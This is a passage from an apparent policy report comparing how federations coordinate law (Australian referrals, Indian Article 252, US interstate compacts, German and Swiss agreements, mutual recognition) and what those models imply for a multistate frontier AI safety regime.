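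A state that objects to a particular effect of the law can take a milder step and declare in its own legislation that the Commonwealth's company law does not apply to a given matter, or that a particular state provision prevails. New South Wales did this in a 2005 act about the liabilities of James Hardie, a former maker of asbestos products. Ledda thinks the clauses that allow this are constitutional, because the states included them in the text they originally referred.

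### Why states became willing to lend

For most of the twentieth century, Australian states rarely used the referral power. In 1915 the state premiers agreed to refer, in identical terms, powers needed for the war, but only the New South Wales parliament did so. Moses, in *Re-evaluating the Role of the Referral Power in Australian Federalism*, counts about three referral acts per state in the 85 years before 1986, and about fourteen per state since. They cover subjects such as terrorism, consumer credit, business names and mutual recognition.

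States were reluctant at first partly because nobody knew whether they could take back a matter they had referred. In 1964 the High Court held that a state could let its governor end a referral by proclamation, but it left open whether parliament could revoke a referral that had no time limit. Ledda argues that it could, because a parliament can ordinarily repeal its own statutes, but a state that sets an end date does not need to rely on that argument. The alternative to referral, amending the Constitution, is very difficult, as voters have approved only 8 of the 45 changes put to them in referendums.

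A state can also wait until another state has referred a matter and the Commonwealth has legislated, then adopt the finished law. Western Australia often does this. In 2011 it adopted the Commonwealth's act on loans secured against personal property, including three sets of amendments already made, and separately allowed the Commonwealth to amend it later. A referral can be useful even if not every state takes part. A scheme for confiscating the proceeds of crime began with New South Wales alone, and South Australia joined later.

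### India's version, which states cannot cancel

The Indian constitution leaves water, land and some other subjects to the states. Under Article 252, the legislatures of two or more states can pass resolutions asking Parliament to legislate on one of these subjects. The act then applies in those states, and any other state can join later by resolution. Only Parliament can amend or repeal the act, using the same procedure of requests and adoptions, so a state legislature cannot change it even for its own territory.

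Twelve states asked for the Water (Prevention and Control of Pollution) Act of 1974. Fifty years later, Parliament replaced prison terms for many offences under the act with financial penalties, but the change applied at first only to Himachal Pradesh, Rajasthan and the union territories, which the central government administers. Every other state had to pass a resolution to adopt it. Under Article 252, a state cannot write its own amendments, but the states need not adopt Parliament's amendments at the same time.

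Repeal can be just as uneven. Parliament limited private holdings of vacant city land in 1976 at the request of several states, and repealed the limits in 1999, at first only for Punjab, Haryana and the union territories. Maharashtra did not adopt the repeal until 2007, so Mumbai kept the limits for eight more years. Before 1999, the state's legislature could not have removed them by itself.

### Are parliaments reduced to ratifying ministers' deals?

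Ministers negotiate most uniform schemes in private and then present their parliaments with a finished text. A member who wants to change one clause will hear that the other governments have already agreed to it. Later amendments may not come before the member's parliament at all. In 2010 an official told a Western Australian committee that "either there is uniformity or there is State sovereignty". Moses complains that, after a referral, voters can no longer hold their state government responsible for the law, and parliaments elected later inherit a referral they did not make. For example, the New South Wales parliament did not have to vote on any of the four extensions of the company law referral.

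The reply is that a state parliament gives up less than it seems to. It can still legislate on a subject it has referred, though a valid Commonwealth law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and it can repeal the act that applies another parliament's text. Hill (2021), in *Avoiding a 'Catch 22'*, tried to find out how often the harm was real by analysing 173 reports from Western Australian parliamentary committees, looking for findings that a bill had encroached on parliament's power to make law. Western Australia has had committees examining uniform bills since 1993, and no other Australian parliament has an equivalent.

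Most of the reports found no encroachment. When the committees did find it, they complained most often about a lack of time. The bill for the national health scheme, for example, reached the state's upper house on 20 May 2010, more than two years after the governments signed their agreement and only six weeks before the scheme was due to start. The committees also objected when ministers controlled the starting date of an act, and when a scheme put budgetary pressure on the state to join.

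The next most common complaint was about applied laws that changed automatically or that the state parliament could not amend. Other bills left most of the policy to regulations or officials, let regulations amend the act itself, or did not require a later review. Hill concludes that encroachment was rare and came from particular practices that drafters could avoid.

That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Hill says a minority of reports found encroachment but does not give the number, and "rare" does not cover cases in which a parliament simply approves a law it cannot amend, which are central to the objection. Hill also points out that a bill that encroached too openly would not have reached a committee. Western Australia's refusal to accept automatic amendments probably kept out many of the schemes its committees would have criticised most.

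Still, the study is good evidence that uniform laws do not in general weaken parliaments. Governments can fix most of the problems the committees found by sending bills earlier and putting more of the policy in the act. Automatic amendment is harder to fix because it also keeps the texts the same. In 2019 the Western Australian committee acknowledged that it gave immediate uniformity but found that it eroded the parliament's sovereignty. The state responded by having amendments laid before parliament, where either house could reject them. This restores some control, but each rejection would make the laws differ again.

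### What a state gives up

| Method | Who changes the common text | What a state can do about an unwanted change | How a state leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model law | Each parliament, for itself | Ignore it | Repeals its own act |
| Applied law with automatic amendment | The host parliament, usually after ministers agree | Pass an act to override it locally | Repeals its applying act |
| Applied law with disallowance | The host parliament | Reject it in parliament | Repeals its applying act |
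| Australian referral of company law | The Commonwealth parliament | Exclude a matter by state law, or end the amendment reference | Governor's proclamation, with six months' notice |
| India's Article 252 | Parliament, at the request of two or more states | Decline to adopt it | Only through an act of Parliament |

A state that applies another parliament's law gives up its vote on each amendment but can leave easily. Referral gives the Commonwealth control of the text, although a council of ministers still examines changes to company law. Referral also brings a single law and a single set of courts, which make leaving more disruptive than repealing an applying act. Under Article 252, a state cannot leave on its own and can still fall behind when Parliament amends the law.

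None of the Australian methods would stop a state from abandoning a costly AI safety duty if it gained by doing so. But they do change what happens when a government does nothing. Under a fully automatic applied law, a state that neglects an amendment keeps the same law as the others and has to vote openly to depart. An expiry date has the opposite effect, since a state that forgot to extend its company law referral would drop out of the scheme. A referral of power over AI safety would be more stable if it lasted until a state chose to end it, but some states might then refuse to refer the power.

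## Compacts and treaties between member states

American states that join a compact make each other a promise that a court would enforce, whereas an Australian state that applies Queensland's health law does not. Compacts are older than the Constitution. In 1785 Maryland and Virginia agreed on rules for fishing and navigation in Chesapeake Bay and the Potomac. Those rules lasted until 1958, according to Every Vote Equal, a book by campaigners for electing the president by national vote. German Länder and Swiss cantons make similar agreements. How firmly such an agreement binds its members depends mostly on the terms for leaving and on whether a court or central government will enforce it.

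### How a compact becomes law

Officials from the interested states negotiate a text, and each legislature then enacts it. The legislatures have to pass essentially the same words, because each enactment accepts an offer that the earlier states made. A legislature that rewrites an important clause may not have joined the compact.

Article I of the Constitution forbids states to make compacts with each other "without the Consent of Congress", but the Supreme Court does not read this literally. Under a test that dates from 1893, a compact needs consent only if it could increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Interstate Compacts* (2023). The law professor Katherine Mims Crocker complains in *A Prophylactic Approach to Compact Constitutionality* that the Court has "essentially read the Compact Clause out of existence".

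Some arrangements between states are not compacts. In 1985 the Court considered matching laws on bank takeovers in Massachusetts and Connecticut. It found no joint body, no action by one state that depended on action by others, no limits that each state had to accept in return, and no restriction on a state's freedom to change its own law, so the states had not needed Congress's consent. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois also lack these features.

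When Congress does consent, the compact becomes federal law as well as a contract, and it overrides any conflicting statute in a member state. Congress can consent in advance, as it did in 1934 for compacts on crime. The states later used that permission for the Interstate Compact for Adult Offender Supervision, which governs people on probation or parole who move to another state. All fifty states belong, and each appoints a commissioner. The commissioners write rules that bind the states as statutes would, and a rule lapses only if a majority of the member legislatures reject it. Amendments don't need each legislature's approval, so the states' texts cannot diverge as they do with model laws.

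A state that breaks a compact can face a suit in the Supreme Court, which hears disputes between states directly. In 2006, for example, Nebraska used about 17 per cent more water from the Republican River than its compact with Kansas and Colorado allowed. In 2015, nine years after the breach, the Court ordered Nebraska to pay Kansas $5.5 million, including $1.8 million of what Nebraska had gained by taking the water.

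The Court will not add duties that the states left out. North Carolina agreed in the 1980s to host a radioactive waste site for a group of southeastern states, and received about $80 million from their commission towards the cost. It stopped work in 1997 and withdrew from the compact in 1999 without building anything. The commission demanded the money back plus a penalty, but in *Alabama v. North Carolina* (2010) the Court found that the compact gave the commission no power to impose one. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court also refused to read into the compact the duty of good faith that ordinary contracts carry.

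### When a state wants to get out

In 1939, West Virginia's legislature approved a compact with seven other states to clean up the Ohio River. Congress consented in 1940, and West Virginia's governor signed it in 1948. The compact required the states to treat their sewage, and a joint commission could order cities and companies to comply. In 1949 the legislature voted $12,250 for the state's share of the commission's costs, but the state auditor, Edgar Sims, refused to pay. West Virginia's highest court backed him, holding that the state constitution did not let the legislature hand its powers to an outside body or commit later legislatures to spending.

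The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *West Virginia ex rel. Dyer v. Sims* (1951). Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that no organ of a single member state could nullify a compact or make the final decision on its meaning. Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result, reasoned that because West Virginia had persuaded the other states and Congress to rely on its promise, it could not use its own constitution to "release herself from an interstate obligation".

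West Virginia had not formally withdrawn, however. The federal government had asked the Court to hold that a state could leave the compact at any time, but Frankfurter declined to decide the question. The U.S. Supreme Court took it up 72 years later in *New York v. New Jersey* (2023).

In 1953 New York and New Jersey set up a joint commission to fight organised crime in the port of New York, mainly by licensing dock workers. About 70 per cent of those workers were then on the New York side. By 2018, according to New Jersey, more than 80 per cent of the hours worked and the cargo were on its side. New Jersey also thought the commission was overregulating the port and holding back jobs. Its legislature passed a law to withdraw from the commission, and New York objected.

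The compact had no clause on leaving. The justices unanimously let New Jersey leave, because under ordinary contract law either party can end an agreement that calls for continuing performance with no end date. They added that states do not lightly give up their power to police their own territory. The ruling does not cover compacts that fix boundaries, divide water or transfer property. Oddly, New Jersey needed New York's agreement to amend the compact but not to leave it.

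The two decisions are compatible. A state must keep its obligations while it is a member, but it may openly withdraw from a regulatory compact if the text does not address withdrawal. States can also write their own terms on withdrawal and duration, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave several examples in a footnote. A state may unilaterally leave the Central Interstate radioactive waste compact, whereas the Snake River compact ends only if both legislatures and Congress agree. The Delaware River Basin compact binds its members for a hundred years.

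### A compact that waits for enough members

Each American state chooses electors, who formally elect the president, and most states give all their electors to the candidate who wins the state. Members of the National Popular Vote compact would instead give theirs to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. A state that did this alone could give its electors to a candidate its voters had rejected, without making the national vote decisive. The compact therefore takes effect only when its members together have at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election.

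Maryland was the first state to join the National Popular Vote Compact, in 2007. Virginia joined in April 2026, when Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the bill (Lopez, 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). This brought the compact to eighteen states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes, a total that was unchanged in early November (Williams, 2026, *National Popular Vote Compact Moves Closer to 270 Votes*). After Democratic gains in that month's state elections, *An effort to circumvent the Electoral College may be within reach* (Lopez, 2026) reported that the compact could soon reach its threshold.

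The last 48 votes will be harder to get than the first 222. In 2024 Kamala Harris won every member state and only one other, New Hampshire, which has four votes. So at least 44 must come from states that Donald Trump won. Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin and New Hampshire together would bring the total to exactly 270, but it would fall short if any of the four refused.

A minimum-participation clause protects states that join a compact early, and signing commits them to very little until enough others join. The number of members is therefore a poor guide to how many would stay once the compact took effect. After the threshold is met, one departure could also suspend the whole scheme. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, a withdrawal in the last six months of a presidential term takes effect only after the next president has taken office. This rule is meant to prevent a state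 from leaving when the polls turn against its preferred candidate. Congress has not consented to the compact, and the campaign for it says consent is unnecessary. No court has yet had to decide whether a state could ignore the six-month rule.

### Why states left three looser schemes

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) is a market in carbon permits for power plants in the northeastern United States. It is based on a memorandum that governors signed in 2005, not a formal compact. The memorandum let any state leave on thirty days' notice, and each state then made its own regulations from a shared model. Permit sales raise money for the states, but power plants pass the cost on to their customers.

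New Jersey took part from the start in 2009 until the end of 2011. Governor Chris Christie, a Republican, withdrew the state, arguing that the scheme taxed electricity without reducing emissions. His Democratic successor, Phil Murphy, ordered a return in January 2018, and the state rejoined the market two years later.

Virginia joined in 2021 and left at the end of 2023. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, called the permit cost a regressive tax on households. A state judge ruled in 2024 that his administration had withdrawn unlawfully because the legislature had required the state to take part. His successor, Spanberger, told legislators in January 2026 that she wanted the state to rejoin.

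Pennsylvania never bought or sold a permit under the scheme. Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, began the process of joining in 2019, although the Republican legislature opposed it. A state court blocked the regulation in 2022 and struck it down the next year as a tax that the legislature had not approved. Governor Josh Shapiro, also a Democrat, gave it up in November 2025 as part of a deal to end a budget dispute that had lasted more than four months.

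These exits followed changes of governor, or conflicts between a governor and the legislature, more than changes in the market. A scheme that governors enter on their own authority tends to last only while those governors are in office. Pennsylvania's absence also weakens the rule in the states that stay, because some generation can move across the border to avoid the permits. Pennsylvania is the country's largest exporter of electricity, and its plants sell into the same grid as those in New Jersey, Maryland and Delaware.

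The Multistate Tax Compact took effect in 1967 and had a commission, but member states could ignore its rules. One clause let a company operating in several states use a standard formula to calculate how much of its income each state could tax. The formula averaged the shares of the company's property, payroll and sales in the state. A company with 10 per cent of its property, 10 per cent of its payroll and 60 per cent of its sales in California would have (10 + 10 + 60) ÷ 3, or about 27 per cent, of its income taxable there. If sales count twice, the figure is (10 + 10 + 60 + 60) ÷ 4 = 35 per cent. States came to prefer counting sales twice because it taxes companies based elsewhere more heavily and favours local employers.

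California began counting sales twice in its tax formula in 1993 but stayed in the compact. Gillette and other companies later claimed the right to use the old formula. The legislature repealed the state's membership in June 2012, so California had departed from the common rule for nineteen years while still listed as a member. A month after the repeal, an appeal court agreed with the companies, but in 2015 the California Supreme Court overturned that ruling and held that the compact had never prevented the change. Michigan lost a similar case to IBM in July 2014. Two months later its legislature repealed the compact with effect from 2008, to avoid refunds of about $1 billion.

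The compact was weak because each state could reject the commission's rules and withdraw whenever it liked. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that, for the same reason, the states had not needed Congress's consent. Illinois, Florida, Indiana and Wyoming had already withdrawn.

The Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC) is a non-profit body that states join by signing a membership agreement. It is not a compact, and no legislature has to enact its terms. It compares its members' voter rolls to find people who have moved, died or registered twice. Members must also write to people who appear eligible but have not registered. Seven states founded it in 2012, and nine left in 2022 and 2023:

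| State | Announced exit | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | January 2022 | Reports about its funding, and possible access to data by partisans |
| Alabama | January 2023 | Privacy of residents' data |
| Florida, Missouri, West Virginia | March 2023 | Partisan influence, data protection, and its refusal to change its rules |
| Ohio, Iowa | March 2023 | Members' failure to agree on reforms |
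| Virginia | May 2023 | Rising costs, privacy, and the loss of other members |
| Texas | July 2023 | Cost, and a new state law on sharing voter data |

All nine had Republican election officials, and the first departure came days after a right-wing website published false claims that ERIC was a left-wing operation. Ohio's secretary of state had praised it as a tool against fraud a month before withdrawing the state. Ohio gained from its neighbours' data and lost nothing by their membership, so the scheme did not reward leaving. Political hostility drove states out anyway, and each departure made the next more likely, since the remaining states had less data and shared the costs among fewer members. Several of the nine have since signed separate agreements to compare voter rolls with one another.

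### German treaties and the broadcasting fee

Broadcasting belongs to the Länder under the German constitution, but public television and radio serve the whole country. The Länder use a state treaty to set the fee that households pay for them. An independent commission recommends the amount, the sixteen heads of government sign the treaty, and all sixteen parliaments must approve it.

In 2020 the commission recommended raising the monthly fee by 86 cents, to €18.36. Fifteen parliaments agreed. In Saxony-Anhalt, Christian Democrats in the governing coalition objected that the parties had promised a stable fee, and they could have defeated the treaty with the votes of the far-right AfD. The Christian Democratic premier, Reiner Haseloff, withdrew the bill in December to save the coalition, and the treaty lapsed everywhere at the end of the year.

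The broadcasters went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in July 2021 that Saxony-Anhalt had violated their constitutional freedom, including their right to adequate funding. The court put the increase into force itself. The Länder shared responsibility for that funding, so one of them could not block it without a good reason. The court could act only because the broadcasters had a constitutional right to the money. Most treaties are not backed by such a right, so a single state's refusal would stand.

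In February 2024 the commission recommended €18.94 from January 2025, but this time several heads of government were unwilling to sign. The two main broadcasters, ARD and ZDF, filed new complaints with the Court in November. In December the heads of government decided to keep the fee at €18.36 until the end of 2026. They also agreed on a new procedure under which an increase would take effect unless a set number of Länder objected. Stopping a large increase would take fewer objections than stopping a small one. In 2026 the commission lowered its recommendation to €18.64 from 2027.

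The Länder decide for each treaty whether to require unanimity. Their 2021 treaty on gambling needed only thirteen ratifications, but Saxony-Anhalt had to be one of them because it was to host the regulator. The Länder had reason to prefer a lower number, since Schleswig-Holstein had stayed out of an earlier version in 2012 and licensed online casinos that the others prohibited. It joined the next year after a change of government, but the licences it had issued ran for years more.

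### Swiss agreements and the cantons that refuse

Switzerland's 26 cantons run their own schools. In 2007 their education ministers adopted an agreement called HarmoS, which sets eleven years of compulsory schooling from age four and common goals for each stage. It took effect in 2009, after the required ten cantons had joined. Fifteen cantons, with about three-quarters of the population, have joined. Seven refused (Lucerne, Graubünden, Thurgau, Nidwalden, Uri, Zug and Appenzell Ausserrhoden), and the other four never decided.

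Most of the refusals came from popular votes in 2008 and 2009. The right-wing Swiss People's Party campaigned against making four-year-olds go to school, and voters cared more about this than about convenience for families who moved between cantons. Withdrawal has had less support than refusal to join, and in 2016 voters in St Gallen rejected it by more than two to one.

Unlike the American states or the Länder, the Swiss cantons can ask their federal parliament to make an agreement between cantons binding on those that refused it. Article 48a of the Swiss constitution allows this only for a short list of subjects, including schools, universities, waste, prisons and specialised medicine. Parliament cannot start the process. At least eighteen cantons must ask for an agreement to bind every canton, and voters can demand a referendum on parliament's decision. If parliament only needs to force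 particular cantons to join, a request from half of the agreement's existing members is enough.

HarmoS is three cantons short of the eighteen needed to ask the federal parliament to bind the rest. The cantons appear never to have used this power for any agreement, and it may have worked mainly as a warning that makes holding out less attractive. It still requires broad support before parliament can act. For a frontier AI rule, such a power would solve the Nevada problem from the first section, in which one state stays outside and attracts the developers. But it depends on a parliament above the cantons that is willing to help.

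### What a compact on frontier AI would need

No American legislature appears to have considered an interstate compact on frontier AI. The nearest proposals have different aims. *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) is about dividing the work between Washington and the states. In September 2026 Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws, called for an independently verified agreement to slow the development of more powerful models, but they addressed their appeal to the companies (Senator Scott Wiener's office, 2026).

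Governors have come closer. In October, Maryland's Wes Moore formed a bipartisan group on AI, citing federal inaction (CBS News, *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction*). Its principles, in the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), are meant to make state rules more consistent. They include independent safety reviews of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘Humans must stay in control’*). But the governors want the federal government to handle national risks, which would include catastrophic misuse of a model.

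A compact would add little if it only repeated the three existing laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) already describes as a de facto national standard. It would be more useful if it kept the laws uniform when they are first revised and made a state answer to the others if it weakened its own. For that, the members would need a commission that could change technical rules, such as the computing threshold or the tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, without a vote in every state legislature.

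Such a commission would probably need congressional approval. States in the insurance compact, which Congress has not approved, let a joint commission set standards for life insurance policies. In 2020 the Colorado Supreme Court held that one of those standards could not override a Colorado statute, because the legislature could not give an interstate body that power without congressional consent. An AI commission would face the same objection, and companies with a lot of money at stake would have reason to raise it. Members would also need congressional approval to shut out models from other states, because courts generally strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state commerce.

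The states could avoid the question of congressional consent by copying the tax compact, which left each member free to ignore the commission, but they would then have roughly what California, New York and Illinois have now. If they asked for consent, Congress could attach conditions or later replace the compact with a weaker federal law. The three states' laws already let a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, and a compact could do the same. That would reduce conflict with Washington, but it would not protect the states' rules from a federal law designed to displace them.

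The entry-into-force rule should require ratification by particular states, especially California, where most of the largest American developers are based. The German Länder similarly required Saxony-Anhalt's ratification. Requiring California's ratification would give it strong bargaining power over the text, but it already has that power.

Under the Ohio River compact, an order against a city or company needs the support of most commissioners from the state where that city or company is located. If an AI compact had the same rule, California's commissioners could block any order against a developer based there, even though those are the orders the other states would most want. The drafters of the river compact probably had to offer this protection to get eight states to sign, and California would very likely ask for it too.

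Any limit on leaving would have to be explicit, because a state can leave a regulatory compact that does not mention withdrawal. Legislatures would be reluctant to accept a ban on leaving when they do not know what models will look like in five years. A notice period of two or three years would be more acceptable. A developer would have to wait that long for looser rules, so a state would have much less reason to leave to attract one. The compact should also state a penalty for members that stop enforcing it, given what happened in North Carolina. Members would still have to detect weak enforcement. Other states could measure the water that Nebraska took from a river, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether California's inspectors had examined a model carefully.

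## Mutual recognition of another state's approval

Compacts take years to negotiate because the members have to agree on one text. Mutual recognition avoids most of that work because each government keeps its own rules and accepts what is lawful elsewhere. This means trusting each other's regulators, and that trust has lasted best where the rules were already similar.

### Australia

Australia's federal parliament passed the Mutual Recognition Act in 1992, using powers that the states had referred to it. If a shop in Adelaide can legally sell a product, a shop in Perth can sell it too, even if the product fails Western Australia's standards on contents, packaging or labelling. State laws on how shops sell things, such as a minimum age for buyers, still apply. The Act permanently exempts a few goods, including firearms, fireworks and gaming machines, and a state can suspend recognition of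 other goods for up to twelve months to protect health, safety or the environment.

Mutual recognition can defeat a policy that a government cares about. In January 2012 Australia's Northern Territory began requiring drinks companies to fund a ten-cent refund on empty bottles and cans. Coca-Cola Amatil and two other companies sued, and in March 2013 the Federal Court held that the Mutual Recognition Act let them sell drinks from other states without joining the scheme. The Territory then had to persuade every other government to agree to a permanent exemption, which it got that August.

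Workers licensed in one state can use two schemes to work in another. Under the 1992 scheme, an electrician with a Victorian licence who wants to work in Perth applies for a Western Australian licence, pays a fee and may start work while the regulator checks whether the two licences cover substantially the same activities. The regulator cannot retest the electrician's skills. Since 2021, a second scheme has let many workers use their home licence in another state without applying, though some must notify the local regulator first. A state can exempt an occupation from the newer scheme for up to five years at a time if it sees a significant risk to the public, workers or the environment.

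The Productivity Commission, which advises Australian governments on economic policy, reported in 2009 that mutual recognition had helped create a seamless national economy but the legislation urgently needed amendment. Its 2015 draft report, *Mutual recognition schemes*, found that the arrangements generally worked well but were at risk of slow erosion, partly because of how regulators applied them.

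The National Competition Council's *Review of Australia’s Mutual Recognition Schemes for Workers* (August 2026) was more critical. Regulators reported about 32,000 applications and notifications in 2025, most of them under the older scheme. States had made roughly 158 exemptions from the newer one, often for security guards, builders, plumbers and teachers. Queensland had not joined it, though in January it agreed to work towards doing so. Mutual recognition needs no common text, but it still works less well when the states' rules diverge, as their licensing rules had. Tasmania has three categories of engineer's licence, Victoria five and Queensland nineteen. Ministers had published lists of equivalent licences to spare regulators the comparison, but most of the lists date from between 2007 and 2015 and nobody has revised them since.

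The governments had already tried to replace recognition in several trades with a national licence, using an applied law hosted by Victoria. They gave up in 2013 because of the cost, doubts about the licensing model and the licence fees that some states stood to lose.

### The European Union

The European Union is not a federation, but its court has imposed mutual recognition of goods on member countries since 1979, when it ruled on Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol. Cassis de Dijon contained between 15 and 20 per cent, so the German authorities would not let the retailer Rewe sell it. Germany argued, among other things, that weak liqueurs could get people used to drinking. The European Court of Justice rejected this argument because Germans could already buy plenty of weaker drinks. It held that a drink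 lawfully sold in one member country should be allowed into the others unless there was a valid reason to keep it out.

Valid reasons for restricting imports from another member state include the grounds listed in the EU treaty, such as health, public security and public morality, and others that the EU Court of Justice has accepted, such as consumer protection. A restriction must also be proportionate to its purpose. In practice, an official in the importing country makes the first decision, and a firm that disagrees has to contest it.

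The EU passed a regulation in 2008 to curb these refusals, but many problems remained, according to the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2017)796*. Its replacement, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2019/515* (2019), has applied since April 2020. A manufacturer can now sign a declaration that its product is lawfully on sale in one EU country, and an authority that wants to block the product elsewhere has to assess it and give reasons. Firms can take disputes to SOLVIT, a free problem-solving service that national governments run.

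Nobody knows how often firms still meet refusals, partly because a firm that expects one may change its product before exporting or not export at all. Jan (2020), in *Increasing Legal Certainty without Trust*, called mutual recognition of goods a failure more than forty years after the Cassis ruling. Jan said that businesses rarely relied on it and doubted that the new regulation would help, but this judgement came only three months after the regulation took effect. The European Commission began its own evaluation in 2024 with a survey of businesses (Government of Ireland, *European Commission targeted consultation on the mutual recognition regulation*, 2024).

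### Canada

Canadian provinces regulate the sale of shares and bonds, and in 2011 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the federal parliament could not take over the whole field. Since 2008 the provinces have run a passport system. A company that wants to raise money files its prospectus with one principal regulator, and that regulator's approval counts in every other province and territory except Ontario. Ontario, home of the Toronto Stock Exchange, wanted a single national regulator instead and never joined. The other regulators accept Ontario's decisions, but a Calgary company seeking investors in Toronto needs decisions from both Alberta and Ontario. Ontario's absence has been tolerable because the provinces, including Ontario, had already written most of their securities rules together.

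In 2025, under pressure from American tariffs, Canadian governments extended recognition to ordinary goods. A federal act passed in June treats goods that cross a provincial border as meeting a federal requirement if they meet a comparable provincial one. It does the same for services and workers' licences, but it does not remove the provinces' own barriers. The Canadian Free Trade Agreement's *Canadian Mutual Recognition Agreement on the Sale of Goods* (2025), signed by the federal government and every province and territory, addresses some of those. Under it, a product that is lawful in one province is lawful in the rest, unless a government has listed in an annex a rule it wants to keep.

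The agreement leaves out food, live animals, alcohol, cannabis, tobacco and plants. Global News (2025) reported that producers in British Columbia were frustrated by the exclusion of alcohol. The law firm Cassels notes that the agreement also exempts municipal rules on sales and does not cover how a shop may sell a product. The Government of Nova Scotia (2025) promised to make exceptions only if necessary. The deadline for putting the agreement into effect was 30 June 2026, so trade figures can't yet show much. The length of the annexes will be an earlier sign of how serious the governments were.

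### The weakest approver

Under mutual recognition, firms can choose the regulator that is easiest to satisfy. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) call this regulatory venue shopping and want governments to align their AI rules partly to prevent it. Australians call it jurisdiction hopping.

Suppose jurisdictions A, B and C each measure how much a new AI model raises an amateur's chance of completing a key step in making a biological weapon. A allows an increase of up to 2 percentage points, B up to 3 and C up to 10. Developers have five models ready, which raise the chance by 1, 2.5, 4, 8 and 15 points.

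| Jurisdiction | Highest increase allowed | Models on sale without recognition | Models on sale with recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 points | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 points | 2 | 4 |
| C | 10 points | 4 | 4 |

Once the three recognise each other's approvals, a developer can get its model approved in C and sell it in all three. Even if A cut its own limit to 0.5 points, it would keep no models out. If C has 2 per cent of the combined population, its legislature sets the standard for the other 98 per cent. A's test now burdens the developers that still apply there and protects nobody, so A has a good reason to drop it.

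Recognition can weaken protection even if all three states set the same limit, because regulators make mistakes. If each regulator catches a dangerous model nine times out of ten, a developer selling only in A has a 10 per cent chance of getting a dangerous model approved there. With recognition, a developer that A has refused can try B and then C, and the chance that at least one approves the model is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The figure would be lower if the regulators used similar tests and so tended to make the same mistakes.

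A Tasmanian plumber tried something similar. According to the National Competition Council, the state's regulator would not upgrade his licence because it could not verify a qualification from a Victorian training provider. He got an equivalent licence in another jurisdiction, where he did not live, and then applied to have Tasmania recognise it. The Act gives regulators little room to refuse in such cases because they have to rely on the first jurisdiction's assessment.

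Sometimes most new entrants to an occupation take the easier route. About 60 per cent of new building surveyors in Victoria in 2024–25 came through recognition of Western Australian licences, more than twice as many as registered locally. The worst case the Council found involved security guards. A fraudulent training provider in Queensland put people from New South Wales through a 130-hour course in three days, and they then got Queensland licences they could use to apply at home. After the authorities stopped this, the practice reappeared in the Australian Capital Territory. New South Wales Police have cancelled about 500 licences obtained through recognition because the original qualifications were fraudulent.

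Still, the Council found little evidence that jurisdiction hopping had lowered safety or quality in general, and no sign that states had loosened their requirements to attract applicants. Requirements for builders had become stricter. The Productivity Commission told the review that it could not find any state whose standards were too lax, and that it thought several were too strict. The designers of the 1992 scheme had hoped that hopping would push states to reconsider needless requirements. Jurisdiction hopping does little harm if even the weakest state's standard is adequate.

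This evidence is reassuring about plumbers but has two limits. First, the Council had poor data, and it suggested that regulators start recording workers' disciplinary history by how they got their licences. Without such records, a modest rise in bad work among interstate licence holders would be hard to detect. Second, a licensed worker must be physically present to do the job and can harm only a limited number of customers, while a wrongly approved AI model could serve every user in the country the next day.

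The 2021 scheme closes one loophole by counting only a licence from the worker's home state. A similar rule for AI could count only the approval of the state where a developer has its headquarters. Developers would find it harder to shop around for a lenient state, but California would decide on approval for most large American developers, and the other states would depend on the regulator with the most local business at stake.

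### Why recognition has needed common minimum standards

The Council found that the Australian schemes worked best where the states' rules were consistent from the start, as they were for gaming technicians, architects and people licensed to handle radiation or pesticides. Industry bodies for refrigeration and surveying reported that national entry requirements removed most of the reason to get licensed in a lenient state and then move to another. The Canadian passport likewise rests on shared securities rules. In the 1980s the EU decided that the Cassis principle was not enough for riskier goods such as machinery and toys, and began to set common safety requirements for them before guaranteeing free movement.

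Part of this pattern arises because governments readily agree to recognise rules that resemble their own. But a case in which standards diverged suggests that similarity still matters after governments agree. In 2024 Western Australia began registering teachers with a one-year postgraduate diploma, although the nationally agreed minimum was two years. Victoria restricted the jobs open to teachers with the shorter qualification, and New South Wales gave them only provisional accreditation. Neither state had to leave the recognition scheme to do this.

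A state can avoid recognising another's approvals by making exceptions, which draws less attention than withdrawing from the scheme. Exceptions let a scheme survive disagreements that would break a common rule, but each one defeats part of its purpose. Some are probably unnecessary, since the Council saw no decline in safety or consumer protection in the states that had made fewer of them. A government that distrusts its neighbours will use exceptions anyway, and firms will learn not to count on recognition, as Jan thinks they have in Europe.

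### Accepting another government's AI tests

Suppose Britain had the power to approve frontier models and asked Japan to accept its approvals. Japan would have to know which version of a model Britain had tested, whether the safeguards were switched on, and what would happen after the next update. It would want to see the tasks and know which tools the model could use, how many attempts it had, and who marked the results. It would also need to know what score would have led Britain to refuse approval, and whether any other government had already refused the same model. Britain might be reluctant to share all this, because developers could train their models on leaked tasks, and detailed questions about biological weapons are dangerous in themselves.

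Government AI safety and security institutes have begun to check how comparable their tests are. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes the first joint exercise, a proof of concept led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) covers a second exercise, which looked at whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

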